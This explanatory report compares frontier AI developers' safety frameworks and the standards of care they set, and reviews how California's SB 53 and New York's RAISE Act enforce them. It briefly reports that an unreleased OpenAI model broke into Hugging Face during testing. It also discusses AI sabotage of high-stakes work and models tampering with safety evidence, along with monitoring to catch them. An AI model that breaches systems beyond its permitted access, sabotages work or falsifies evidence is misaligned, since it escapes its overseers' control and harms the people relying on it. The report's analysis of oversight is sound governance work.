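# Standards of care in frontier AI safety frameworks and how they can be reviewed

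## What are a safety framework and a standard of care?

A frontier AI safety framework is a published policy in which a developer of the most capable AI models explains how it will assess and reduce the severe risks those models could pose. These catastrophic risks include help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control. In December 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, listed twelve companies with such a framework in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Companies wrote the first frameworks as voluntary promises, but legislators now draw on them, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out. It therefore matters more what a company has promised and whether anyone could show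 that it broke the promise.

The standard of care is the level of precaution that a duty requires, and reviewers, regulators and courts judge conduct against it. For example, one company might promise to keep the risk from its models below a fixed level, while another promises to do everything feasible to reduce the risk. If both work hard but each releases a model whose risk is above that level, the first company has broken its promise, but the second may well have kept its own.

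These companies are frontier developers, a term with no single definition. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) define frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises whenever the best models improve. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) instead defines a frontier developer as one that has "trained or initiated the training" of a model using a very large amount of computing power, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A company that only builds a product on another company's model falls outside that definition. The law also has a separate category for large frontier developers.

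### From a threat to a release decision

Most frameworks follow roughly the same sequence, though their vocabulary and layout differ. The first step is threat modelling. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes this as mapping the ways someone could use a model to cause a disaster. The developer asks who the attacker might be, what the attacker cannot do today, and whether a model could provide what is missing. For biological weapons, the missing element is largely expertise. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) gives the example of a future model that walks a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols in detail.

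The developer uses the threat to describe a capability threshold, the level of model ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. For biological weapons, it might be the ability to give significant help to someone with only an undergraduate science degree. The threshold is only a proxy for risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that it captures the possibility of harm but often neglects outside factors, such as the number of capable attackers.

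Then the developer tests the model. The tests have to draw out everything the model can do, because an inadequate test will place a dangerous model below the threshold. Seven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared include a commitment on this. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without restrictions. Others limit what users can get out of the model through refusal training, filters on requests and answers, and monitoring for misuse.

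The developer then assesses the risk again. The risk that remains with the safeguards in place is the residual risk, and the release decision depends on it. If it is still too high, the developer adds more safeguards and reassesses, holds the model back, or withdraws it if it has already been released. In METR's 2023 illustration, a developer that could not stop its model from helping with bioweapons would have to keep the model from everyone, including its own staff, and one that could not secure the weights would have to stop building further models of that kind until it could. By METR's later count, nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development.

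### Where the frameworks came from

Anthropic (2023) published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. It sorted models into safety levels, with stricter requirements at each higher level, loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Anthropic acknowledged that the scheme implied a pause in training if its safety measures fell behind. It credited the idea to ARC Evals, now called METR, which published its own version a week later. Some readers worried that METR was offering such policies as a substitute for regulation, so in October it reworded the text to make clear that it was not. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework.

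The practice spread through the AI Seoul Summit, where the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024 that sixteen companies had agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to go ahead with a model only if they judged that residual risk would stay below those thresholds. In the extreme case they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies choose the thresholds themselves, but under the agreement it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached them. Four more companies signed later. Ten months after the French summit, METR counted twenty signatories and twelve published frameworks.

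### Duty and standard

Lawyers distinguish between a duty and a standard of care. A duty concerns to whom a developer owes care, which might be its customers, strangers whom a misused model could injure, or a state regulator. A standard of care concerns how much care the developer owes them. The two can have different origins. SB 53 legally requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but the developers choose the thresholds in it. In a purely voluntary framework, the standard may be demanding even though the developer owes no duty to anyone who can enforce it.

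Five kinds of standard cover most of what developers, legislators and safety regulators use. The promises in the table are invented examples of typical wording.

| Standard of care | Example of a promise | What a reviewer must establish to find a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit on risk | "No model of ours will add more than a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack." | Residual risk was above the limit. |
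| Reasonable care | "We will test for weapons-related abilities as a prudent developer would." | What a prudent developer would have done with the same knowledge, and that this one did less. |
| Whatever is feasible | "We will adopt every feasible protection against theft of our weights." | A particular safeguard was missing, and the developer could have had it in place in time at a bearable cost. |
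| Matching peers | "Our misuse filters will be at least as strong as those of any leading rival." | Which rivals count, what filters they had, and that the developer's were weaker. |
| Following a procedure | "We will publish a risk assessment every six months." | The developer skipped the step or took it late. |

An absolute limit applies regardless of the cost or effort of meeting it. Ziosi and colleagues cite examples from two older industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, and in British nuclear regulation, a risk of death above one in ten thousand per plant-year is unacceptable. Engineers in those fields can often work from records of how often components have failed. AI developers have no comparable records for a pandemic started with a chatbot's help, and according to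 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), their frameworks typically contain no explicit numerical risk limits. When a limit is stated only in words, reviewers have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough, which is hard to distinguish from judging whether the developer took reasonable care.

A reasonable care standard compares the developer with an imaginary person. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal analysis of fault in AI systems, proposes a "reasonable AI developer" who has the prudence of an expert in the field. It treats design choices as the evidence: how robust the safeguards were, whether humans had oversight, and what constraints the developer imposed in training. The standard adapts to new knowledge without anyone rewriting it, but competent experts can disagree about what the imaginary developer would have done. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) warn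 in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that when a commitment is open to interpretation, reviewers may report that they cannot tell whether the company complied.

A feasibility standard can be stricter than reasonable care or much more lenient, depending on the state of technology. A developer must keep adding safeguards as long as workable ones exist, even if its competitors have stopped. But when no workable safeguard exists, the developer meets the standard however high the remaining risk. Safety regulators often deal with this by combining standards. Under the principle of reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", some risks are intolerable whatever the cost of avoiding them, and some are small enough to accept. The operator must keep reducing risks that fall between these two levels where that is reasonably practicable.

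Matching peers requires the reviewer to know about several companies. It also involves marginal risk, the risk that a developer's model adds to what other available models already pose. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of getting working weapons instructions from the best available model, and a 3% chance with a new model whose safeguards are on. The new model's residual risk is the whole 3%. Its marginal risk is one percentage point, because an attacker who simply picks the more helpful model gains only that much from the release. After ten releases that each add one point, whichever companies make them, the attacker's chance is 12%. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". Developers can avoid it by measuring against a fixed baseline, such as the world of 2023, but then a cautious company may have to hold back while less careful rivals continue.

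Procedural promises are the easiest to check, often from dates and documents alone, but they establish the least, because a company can hold every meeting, publish every assessment on time and still release something dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges this limit, stating that the outside review the company will commission about once a year will cover procedural compliance, "not substantive outcomes".

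### Cost, time and information

A safeguard is feasible if a developer could put it in place, given its cost, the time needed, and what the developer knew or should have known. The feasibility standard depends entirely on this, and reasonable care depends on it partly, because a prudent expert would not attempt a safeguard that can't be put in place.

Cost, time and information should be considered separately because a safeguard can fail on one and pass on the other two. Engineers know how to build a second model that screens every conversation for signs of weapons work, and they could do it fairly quickly, but it adds computing cost to every request and will sometimes block legitimate scientists. For other safeguards, time can be a bigger obstacle than cost. METR wrote in 2023 that protection against the most extreme capabilities might need advances in basic science, on a timetable nobody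 could predict. A team might also be able to install a cheap filter in a week, but not do so because nobody realised the model needed one. The definition includes what a developer *should* have known so that a company can't excuse itself by not looking for risks.

They also affect one another. An early warning gives engineers more time, which usually makes the work cheaper. A developer that runs its tests a week before launch can truthfully say it had no time to build the safeguard, so a reviewer has to ask when the developer could first have known the safeguard was needed, as well as how long the work would have taken.

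The company holds most of the evidence on these points. To assess cost, a reviewer would want records of engineers' hours, computing bills and the revenue that a delay would forgo. For time, they would want project plans and release schedules, and for information, test results and staff warnings to managers. Homewood and colleagues describe an inherent information asymmetry between the people who carry out a framework and practically everyone else, including the company's own board and senior management. They sort the material a reviewer might use into four types: structural (public documents, organisation charts), procedural (internal reports), operational (staff interviews) and technical (code, monitoring systems). An outsider with no special access sees little beyond the public structural material.

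There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. A full description of a company's security would help a thief, and the Seoul commitments let signatories withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. Secrecy still makes outside checking harder, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the scarcity of public information among the reasons why external assessments of compliance remain limited. Some of the evidence may not exist, because nobody has a good estimate of what a safeguard would cost until someone plans it. The developer is the natural party to do that planning, but it would also have to pay for the safeguard.

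Outsiders have some evidence of their own about which safeguards are feasible, because if one company runs a safeguard, another could probably run it too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the company's ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters against bioweapons misuse, "did prove feasible" after it switched them on in May 2025, and that some other companies have since built similar filters. A developer of similar size that called such filters impossible would now need to explain why. Outsiders can make this comparison only for safeguards that someone has already built and disclosed.

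## What do developers' own frameworks oblige them to do?

In the first half of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised a result, namely that the risk from their models would stay below a limit. Neither company put a number on that limit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards "that will keep risks below acceptable levels". OpenAI (2025), summarising its framework for the Paris summit, wrote that it would continue developing a model only if the model's risk score, with safeguards in place, was "high" or below. The next score up was "critical".

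Anthropic no longer makes that promise unilaterally, and OpenAI has announced it is rewriting its framework. Much of what the companies are now obliged to do under their own documents depends on their executives' judgement, and some of it depends on what their rivals do.

### The duties side by side

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 around two capability thresholds, High and Critical. Before OpenAI deploys a model that reaches High, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For one that reaches Critical, it also needs such safeguards during development. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. The framework states its limit on risk in words, not numbers, and OpenAI judges what is sufficient.

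The Critical threshold first mattered in the summer of 2026. On 18 August OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, after one of its unreleased models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing and early evidence suggested that another, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI also said on 18 August that its Preparedness Framework no longer fitted the systems it was building and would be rewritten. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold, still using the existing framework. Anyone checking OpenAI's conduct in this period will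 need to know which version of the framework was in force on the day of each decision.

Under its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind prepares a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a critical capability level. A safety case is a structured argument that the model's risk is acceptably low, and a governance body inside the company decides whether it is adequate. Google also warned that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

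Meta's framework of February 2025 set two thresholds. Meta would stop developing a model that could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, and would not release one that gave significant help towards such an attack, unless safeguards brought the risk down. The word "uniquely" makes the first threshold depend on marginal risk, so a model does not reach it if an attacker could get the same help from another company's model.

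xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used numbers. In August 2025 it set a condition for deployment that a model answer fewer than one in twenty of the dangerous requests in its tests. It also required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. An outsider with the test set could check both promises in an afternoon. But they limit behaviour on a test, and a model that refuses 96% of dangerous requests may still answer the one an attacker needs.

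| Framework | What sets the duty | Kind of standard | Who decides | What can loosen it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Safeguards that keep risks "below acceptable levels" | Absolute limit, in words | Anthropic's executives | A rival passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "Maintain or improve" existing bioweapons safeguards; publish Risk Reports that weigh risks against benefits | Procedure, with a minimum level for some safeguards; matching peers in some scenarios | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and a trust | Losing a lead, or lacking evidence that rivals are safe |
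| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | Absolute limit, in words | OpenAI's leadership | A rival releasing a dangerous model without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | An adequate safety case before release | Absolute limit, in words | A governance body inside the company | Other developers not adopting similar measures |
| Meta, February 2025 | No development of a model that would "uniquely enable" catastrophe, unless mitigated | Limit on marginal risk | Meta's leadership | The same help being available elsewhere |
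| xAI, August 2025 | Fewer than one in twenty dangerous requests answered | Numerical limit on test results | xAI | A change of test |

These companies usually describe a limit in words and judge for themselves whether they have stayed within it. None promises to adopt every feasible safeguard, and none measures itself against what a prudent developer would do. Each company can amend its own framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed. This gives reviewers a dated record of changes, but it doesn't prevent the company from lowering a standard it is about to miss.

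Some companies now keep a separate document for legal purposes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers how to decide whether a risk is acceptable, risk tiers for threats such as cyber offence and loss of control, and changes to the framework itself. When OpenAI (2026) published the document on 28 May, it said the document shows how its practices align with Californian and European rules, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also uses separate compliance documents for legal definitions and requirements that differ from its policy. Readers therefore need both kinds of document to learn what either company is obliged to do, and the more ambitious promises may be in the kind that no regulator enforces.

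### Anthropic's three columns

Anthropic rewrote its policy more thoroughly than the other companies. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It loosened the details over the following two years. In October 2024 it replaced tests specified in advance with a general case that a model was far enough from a threshold, and made its required safeguards less prescriptive. In May 2025, shortly before activating its ASL-3 security level, it stopped requiring that level to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic kept its basic promise not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards through both changes.

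Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic has revised the text four times since, and on 2 December it still listed version 3.4, in effect from 8 July, as current. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is built around a three-column table that lists capability thresholds, what Anthropic plans to do at each one regardless of what other companies do, and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

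| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help for people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or strengthen the existing filters, access controls and security | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to design new weapons of that kind | Apply protections at least as strong to a wider set of uses; advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument, but covering well-funded teams, with much stronger security |
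| AI systems with enough access and skill to sabotage high-stakes work | Describe capabilities, behaviour, monitoring and risk in Risk Reports | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automated research | Ambitious security projects, comprehensive logging of AI development, alignment assessments, better internal attack testing | A strong argument covering attackers backed by leading states, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

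Anthropic's planned safeguards are closest to the industry recommendation for the simplest weapons, where the company expects to meet the recommendation continuously but will not guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. The gap is wider for novel weapons. The recommendation would probably require security around SL4, the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, meant to withstand most operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic's plan for that threshold doesn't mention SL4 or any expectation of meeting the recommendation. For automated research, the company writes that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but cannot make guarantees about how safe such advanced AI will be.

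Some of the industry recommendations are demanding. At the automated research threshold, a developer should be able to argue that even employees with the most access, including the chief executive, could not get significant help from its models in causing a catastrophe. That would mean restricting the internal tools its own researchers use, which often have weaker safeguards than the public product. Anthropic calls these recommendations a "north star" for its planning, so a reviewer could not find the company in breach of its policy simply for falling short of them.

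Anthropic's obligations that don't depend on its rivals are narrower. It must keep its bioweapons safeguards at least as robust as they are now. It must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for improving its safeguards, though it describes the goals as "not hard commitments". The company promises to grade itself openly against them and to try not to weaken a goal merely because it can't reach it. In April 2026, Anthropic reported meeting two of its goals: launching a set of unconventional security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Completing the work was enough to meet both goals, whether or not it made Anthropic's models safer.

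The remaining duty is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, Anthropic must assess the absolute risk left after safeguards, discuss whether its models have crossed a threshold, and, where relevant, state whether it thinks it is meeting the industry recommendation. It must then explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks and, if so, why. Because this test weighs risks against benefits rather than against an acceptable level of risk, a model could pass with a risk that Anthropic itself considers significant, if the company believes the benefits are large enough. The policy sets no standard for how large the benefits must be to justify a given risk.

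If Anthropic describes a safeguard in a Risk Report, it must either keep to the description or track and report noteworthy departures from it, usually in the next report. It also accepts that it should make a "strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly raise the risk. Suppose the company reports that two people must approve every copy of a model's weights, and later drops the rule to save time. If it reports the change and can show it tried to keep the risk down by other means, it has probably kept its commitments.

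### What counts as a strong argument

The central requirement in the industry recommendations is that, at each threshold, a developer "should make a strong argument" that a particular harm will not happen or will not become significantly more likely. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy attached lists of controls to each safety level. Anthropic now considers such lists too rigid for future models, because it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which safeguards will be enough.

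Sabotage by AI systems is the clearest example of how the argument is supposed to develop. While sabotage is merely plausible, a developer can rely mostly on showing that its models are not capable of carrying it out unnoticed. As the models improve, that argument fails and others have to replace it. The developer might divide up its systems so that no model has access to everything, have people review the code that models write, monitor what the models do, and gather evidence that they have no tendency to deceive. At the automated research threshold, AI systems may be doing much of the safety analysis, so Anthropic recommends that the developer consider carefully whether its own models have tampered with the evidence.

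This standard has an advantage over a bare duty of reasonable care because the developer has to make the case. If nobody knows whether a safeguard works, the developer's argument is weak and it has failed to meet the standard. Under a duty of reasonable care, someone alleging carelessness would normally have to show what a careful developer would have done. The standard also lets developers choose cheaper or better safeguards as they appear.

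"Strong" is hard to define because two competent people can disagree about the same argument. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It would prefer third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which arguments are adequate. Until then, it suggests that auditors or standards bodies could review arguments voluntarily. For Anthropic's own models, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate, and on any release that depends on it. The policy provides for outside review in some circumstances, but the reviewer only comments.

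Some of the comparisons use a fixed baseline. Anthropic measures the novel weapons threshold against what a team would need without help from recent AI, and gives the example of a world with only the best models of 2023, so a rival's release doesn't change the baseline. The recommendation is still hard to apply because a reviewer must decide whether an attacker has become "significantly" more likely to succeed, and Anthropic doesn't say what percentage counts as significant.

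### Promises that depend on rivals

In an appendix, Anthropic commits, under certain conditions, to following its own recommendations for the industry. The commitments concern models it calls "highly capable", meaning those that cross its automated research threshold.

If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and there is "clear evidence" that no competitor will have one soon, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument, but only while it believes its lead is significant. Suppose it is eight months ahead and needs a year to finish its safeguards. It must wait for some months, but that duty ends once it judges that its lead is no longer significant, even though the safeguards are unfinished.

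The other commitment to delay applies when the leading companies are all careful. The condition is that Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell, and delay until it does. A further clause, on matching a single safeguard that a rival has adopted, does not firmly commit Anthropic to delay.

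So Anthropic makes no commitment to delay in the situation people worry about most, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing even where the listed commitments don't apply, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but a reviewer can't enforce a freedom to pause.

A single competitor whose safety Anthropic cannot establish is enough to keep the commitment on matching careful rivals from applying, just as a careless competitor would be. Companies keep most of their safety evidence private, so Anthropic may be unable to establish that a rival is safe even when it is. Anthropic expects this and writes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. It hopes developers will invest in safety demonstrations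 that others can check.

These commitments may soon matter in practice. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 that it had met the automated research threshold on the basis of expected future models, though it did not think its newest released model had met it. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers thought the company's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

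OpenAI's framework takes the opposite approach to rivals. Its requirements apply by default, but if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of capability. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also conclude that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

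When a company knows little about its competitors, OpenAI's clause still binds OpenAI, because it cannot confirm that a rival has been careless, while Anthropic's clause does not bind Anthropic, because it cannot show that its rivals have been careful. On paper, this makes OpenAI's rule stricter. However, its "more protective than the rival" standard could require very little if the rival has almost no safeguards. The condition on overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI assesses that too, and the assessment is easier to pass once the rival's model is already available to attackers.

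### When marginal risk carries the decision

Anthropic's Risk Reports must meet extra requirements when the company concludes that AI systems like its own impose a high absolute risk on the world, but justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution is small. Anthropic must then compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

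If this reasoning plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the report, in addition to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The trust has no financial stake in the company and can elect some of its directors. For other Risk Reports, the executives decide and then inform the board and the trust.

This check is useful because it puts the most tempting excuse in front of people who are further from the commercial pressure. Its weakness is that executives don't need the extra approval if they judge that absolute risk is low, since they then have no need to compare themselves with rivals, or if they treat the comparison as a minor consideration. A reviewer testing the clause would therefore start with the reports that did not go to the board for approval, and ask whether the case for low absolute risk was strong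 enough without the comparison.

Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other models. This makes it harder to present a small marginal risk as a small total risk. The company could already lower its required safeguards under the May 2025 version of its framework if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, and it promised a similar acknowledgement if it did so.

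### The argument over the rewrite

Anthropic's reason for the change is a collective action problem, in which no developer acting alone can secure the result they all want. The total risk depends on every leading developer. If one pauses to build safeguards while the others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. The world could end up less safe than if that developer had carried on. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

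Whether the argument works depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose four developers each add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. If the careful one pauses and the others don't, the total is three points. If it continues, it adds its own point, but its research makes the other three safer. Continuing is the better choice only if that research cuts the others' risk by more than a third. If the careful developer's models add only 0.3 points, a cut of just over a tenth is enough. If its presence makes the others race harder, the research has to offset that added risk too.

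In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive writes that a leading company can pull others towards better practices, but accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field" (Amodei, 2026). He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, though he now favours slowing down.

A more general difficulty is that every developer can argue that the others would continue anyway and that it is more responsible than they are. If all of them act on this argument, nobody pauses, and the total risk is higher than any of them would have chosen. Anthropic tries to avoid this by committing to show restraint when its competitors do. This can only work if the companies can see what the others are doing.

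The other dispute is about whether Anthropic abandoned its promises when it rewrote its policy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that it had. Defenders of the rewrite reply that the old policy was less binding than it seemed, because Anthropic could always revise it and had warned that it might relax key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

The text partly supports both sides. It contained the warning, but Anthropic also called the policy "a public commitment" in the opening lines of the 2025 version, and in its notes on the October 2024 version it said it was "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards. A reader could reasonably have taken those words at face value. The company also dropped the promise before the situation that was supposed to justify dropping it had arisen, which is awkward. Under the old exception, Anthropic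 would have had to identify a rival that had gone ahead without equivalent safeguards. It no longer needs an exception because the policy no longer contains the unconditional duty.

The change is also in tension with the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic promised to hold a model back altogether in the extreme case. Version 3.4 contains no unconditional promise of that kind.

The new policy is arguably better in other respects. Anthropic now has to publish its view of absolute risk on a regular schedule and defend its decisions to continue. A company that expects to break a promise under pressure may also do more good by explaining honestly what it will do. The old promise would have been worth more only if Anthropic had paused when the time came, and nobody can now find out whether it would have.

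### How the frameworks scored

The most detailed comparison of the frameworks predates these changes. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study, scored twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, with a median of 18%. Vague commitments were a common weakness.

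Low scores of this kind do not establish that the companies are careless. The researchers graded documents, and a company may take precautions it never wrote down or fail to follow the ones it did. The choice of criteria also matters. For example, developers may be unable to set a numerical limit on risk without the failure records that older industries have. Vagueness is harder to excuse on those grounds, since a company can state exactly who will decide, by what date and on what evidence, without any advance in the science of risk.

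The scores are also out of date for at least one of the leading companies. The study graded the policy that Anthropic replaced in February 2026, which included a promise to hold back models without adequate safeguards. The current version would probably score worse on conditions for pausing and better on regular reporting, and it is hard to guess which would affect the overall score more. OpenAI's score will also be out of date once the company finishes the rewrite it announced in August.

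## What standard does the law add?

Since 1 January 2026, California law has required large AI developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, but it lets them choose their own level of care. A framework can gain legal force in two other ways. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties that developers can meet by following an official code of practice, which pushes them towards the best methods available. In a negligence case, after someone has been hurt, a judge or jury decides how careful the developer should have been and may treat a framework as evidence.

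### California enforces the developer's own promises

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. This requirement applies to companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and risks from internal use.

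SB 53 requires developers to describe their approach, which is a much weaker duty than reaching a given level of safety. It doesn't set a threshold, name a safeguard that every developer must have, or limit residual risk. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, points out that neither state's law explicitly requires any specific test, so it is unclear how much testing is enough. California's legislators wrote in the act's opening findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, but these findings don't create a duty.

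Suppose one developer promises that two employees will approve every copy of its model weights, and another promises "appropriate controls on access". At each company, an employee then copies the weights without anyone else's approval. The first developer has violated SB 53, but the second probably hasn't, unless the state can show that the developer's controls were inappropriate.

SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large frontier developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, so a company that sincerely says it is following its framework, without having checked, could still be liable.

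This exception applies only to statements, and nothing in the text excuses a developer that honestly tried to follow its framework and failed. In this respect SB 53 is stricter than a duty of reasonable care, because a company can break the law by missing a target that no prudent developer would have set itself.

The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. For the smallest company covered, that is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, so a safeguard switched off for a hundred days might count as one violation or many.

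A developer can also change its framework, and even weaken it, without anyone's approval, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. If a company includes a stricter rule, such as Anthropic's promise of same-day publication, in the framework it publishes under SB 53, the state can enforce that rule.

The law sets a firmer standard for marginal risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore disregard information that an attacker could find in a library, but not information available only from another developer's model.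 This is close to the fixed baseline that Anthropic uses for novel weapons, and quite different from Meta's test of whether a model could "uniquely enable" an attack.

California nearly adopted a broader standard. SB 1047, an earlier bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Under that duty, a court could have considered whether a developer's safeguards were good enough, as well as whether they matched the company's description of them. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that SB 53 later lost safety and liability provisions too, after lobbying by the technology industry.

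In September 2026, Pho reported that the law had not covered that summer's hack by an OpenAI model, and that Wiener thought this was a mistake (*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Under the law's narrow definitions, for example, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

### New York removed its limit on releases

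New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, went further than SB 53 in the version the legislature passed in June 2025. It would have barred a large developer from deploying a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through certain weapons or through an AI system acting largely on its own. The developer would also have had to put "appropriate safeguards" in place before release and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Penalties would have been up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

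The release bar was only partly a rule of strict liability, which means liability without fault, although the *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2025) classified it that way. The state could have sued before anyone was hurt, and a developer could have broken the rule despite working hard to keep it. But a court would still have had to decide which risks were unreasonable, which is difficult without asking what safeguards were available and what they would have cost.

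The bill dealt with feasibility more directly where a third person caused the harm. If a terrorist misused a model, the harm would have counted against the developer only if its activities were a substantial factor, the misuse was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, better security or other protocols. So the harm would not have counted against the developer if no workable safeguard existed.

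Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

Amendments to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced the original article with one modelled on California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets no limit on a model's risk at release. A large developer must publish a framework and comply with it, and the ban on misleading statements has the same exception for good faith and reasonableness. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Private citizens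 can't sue over violations under the act.

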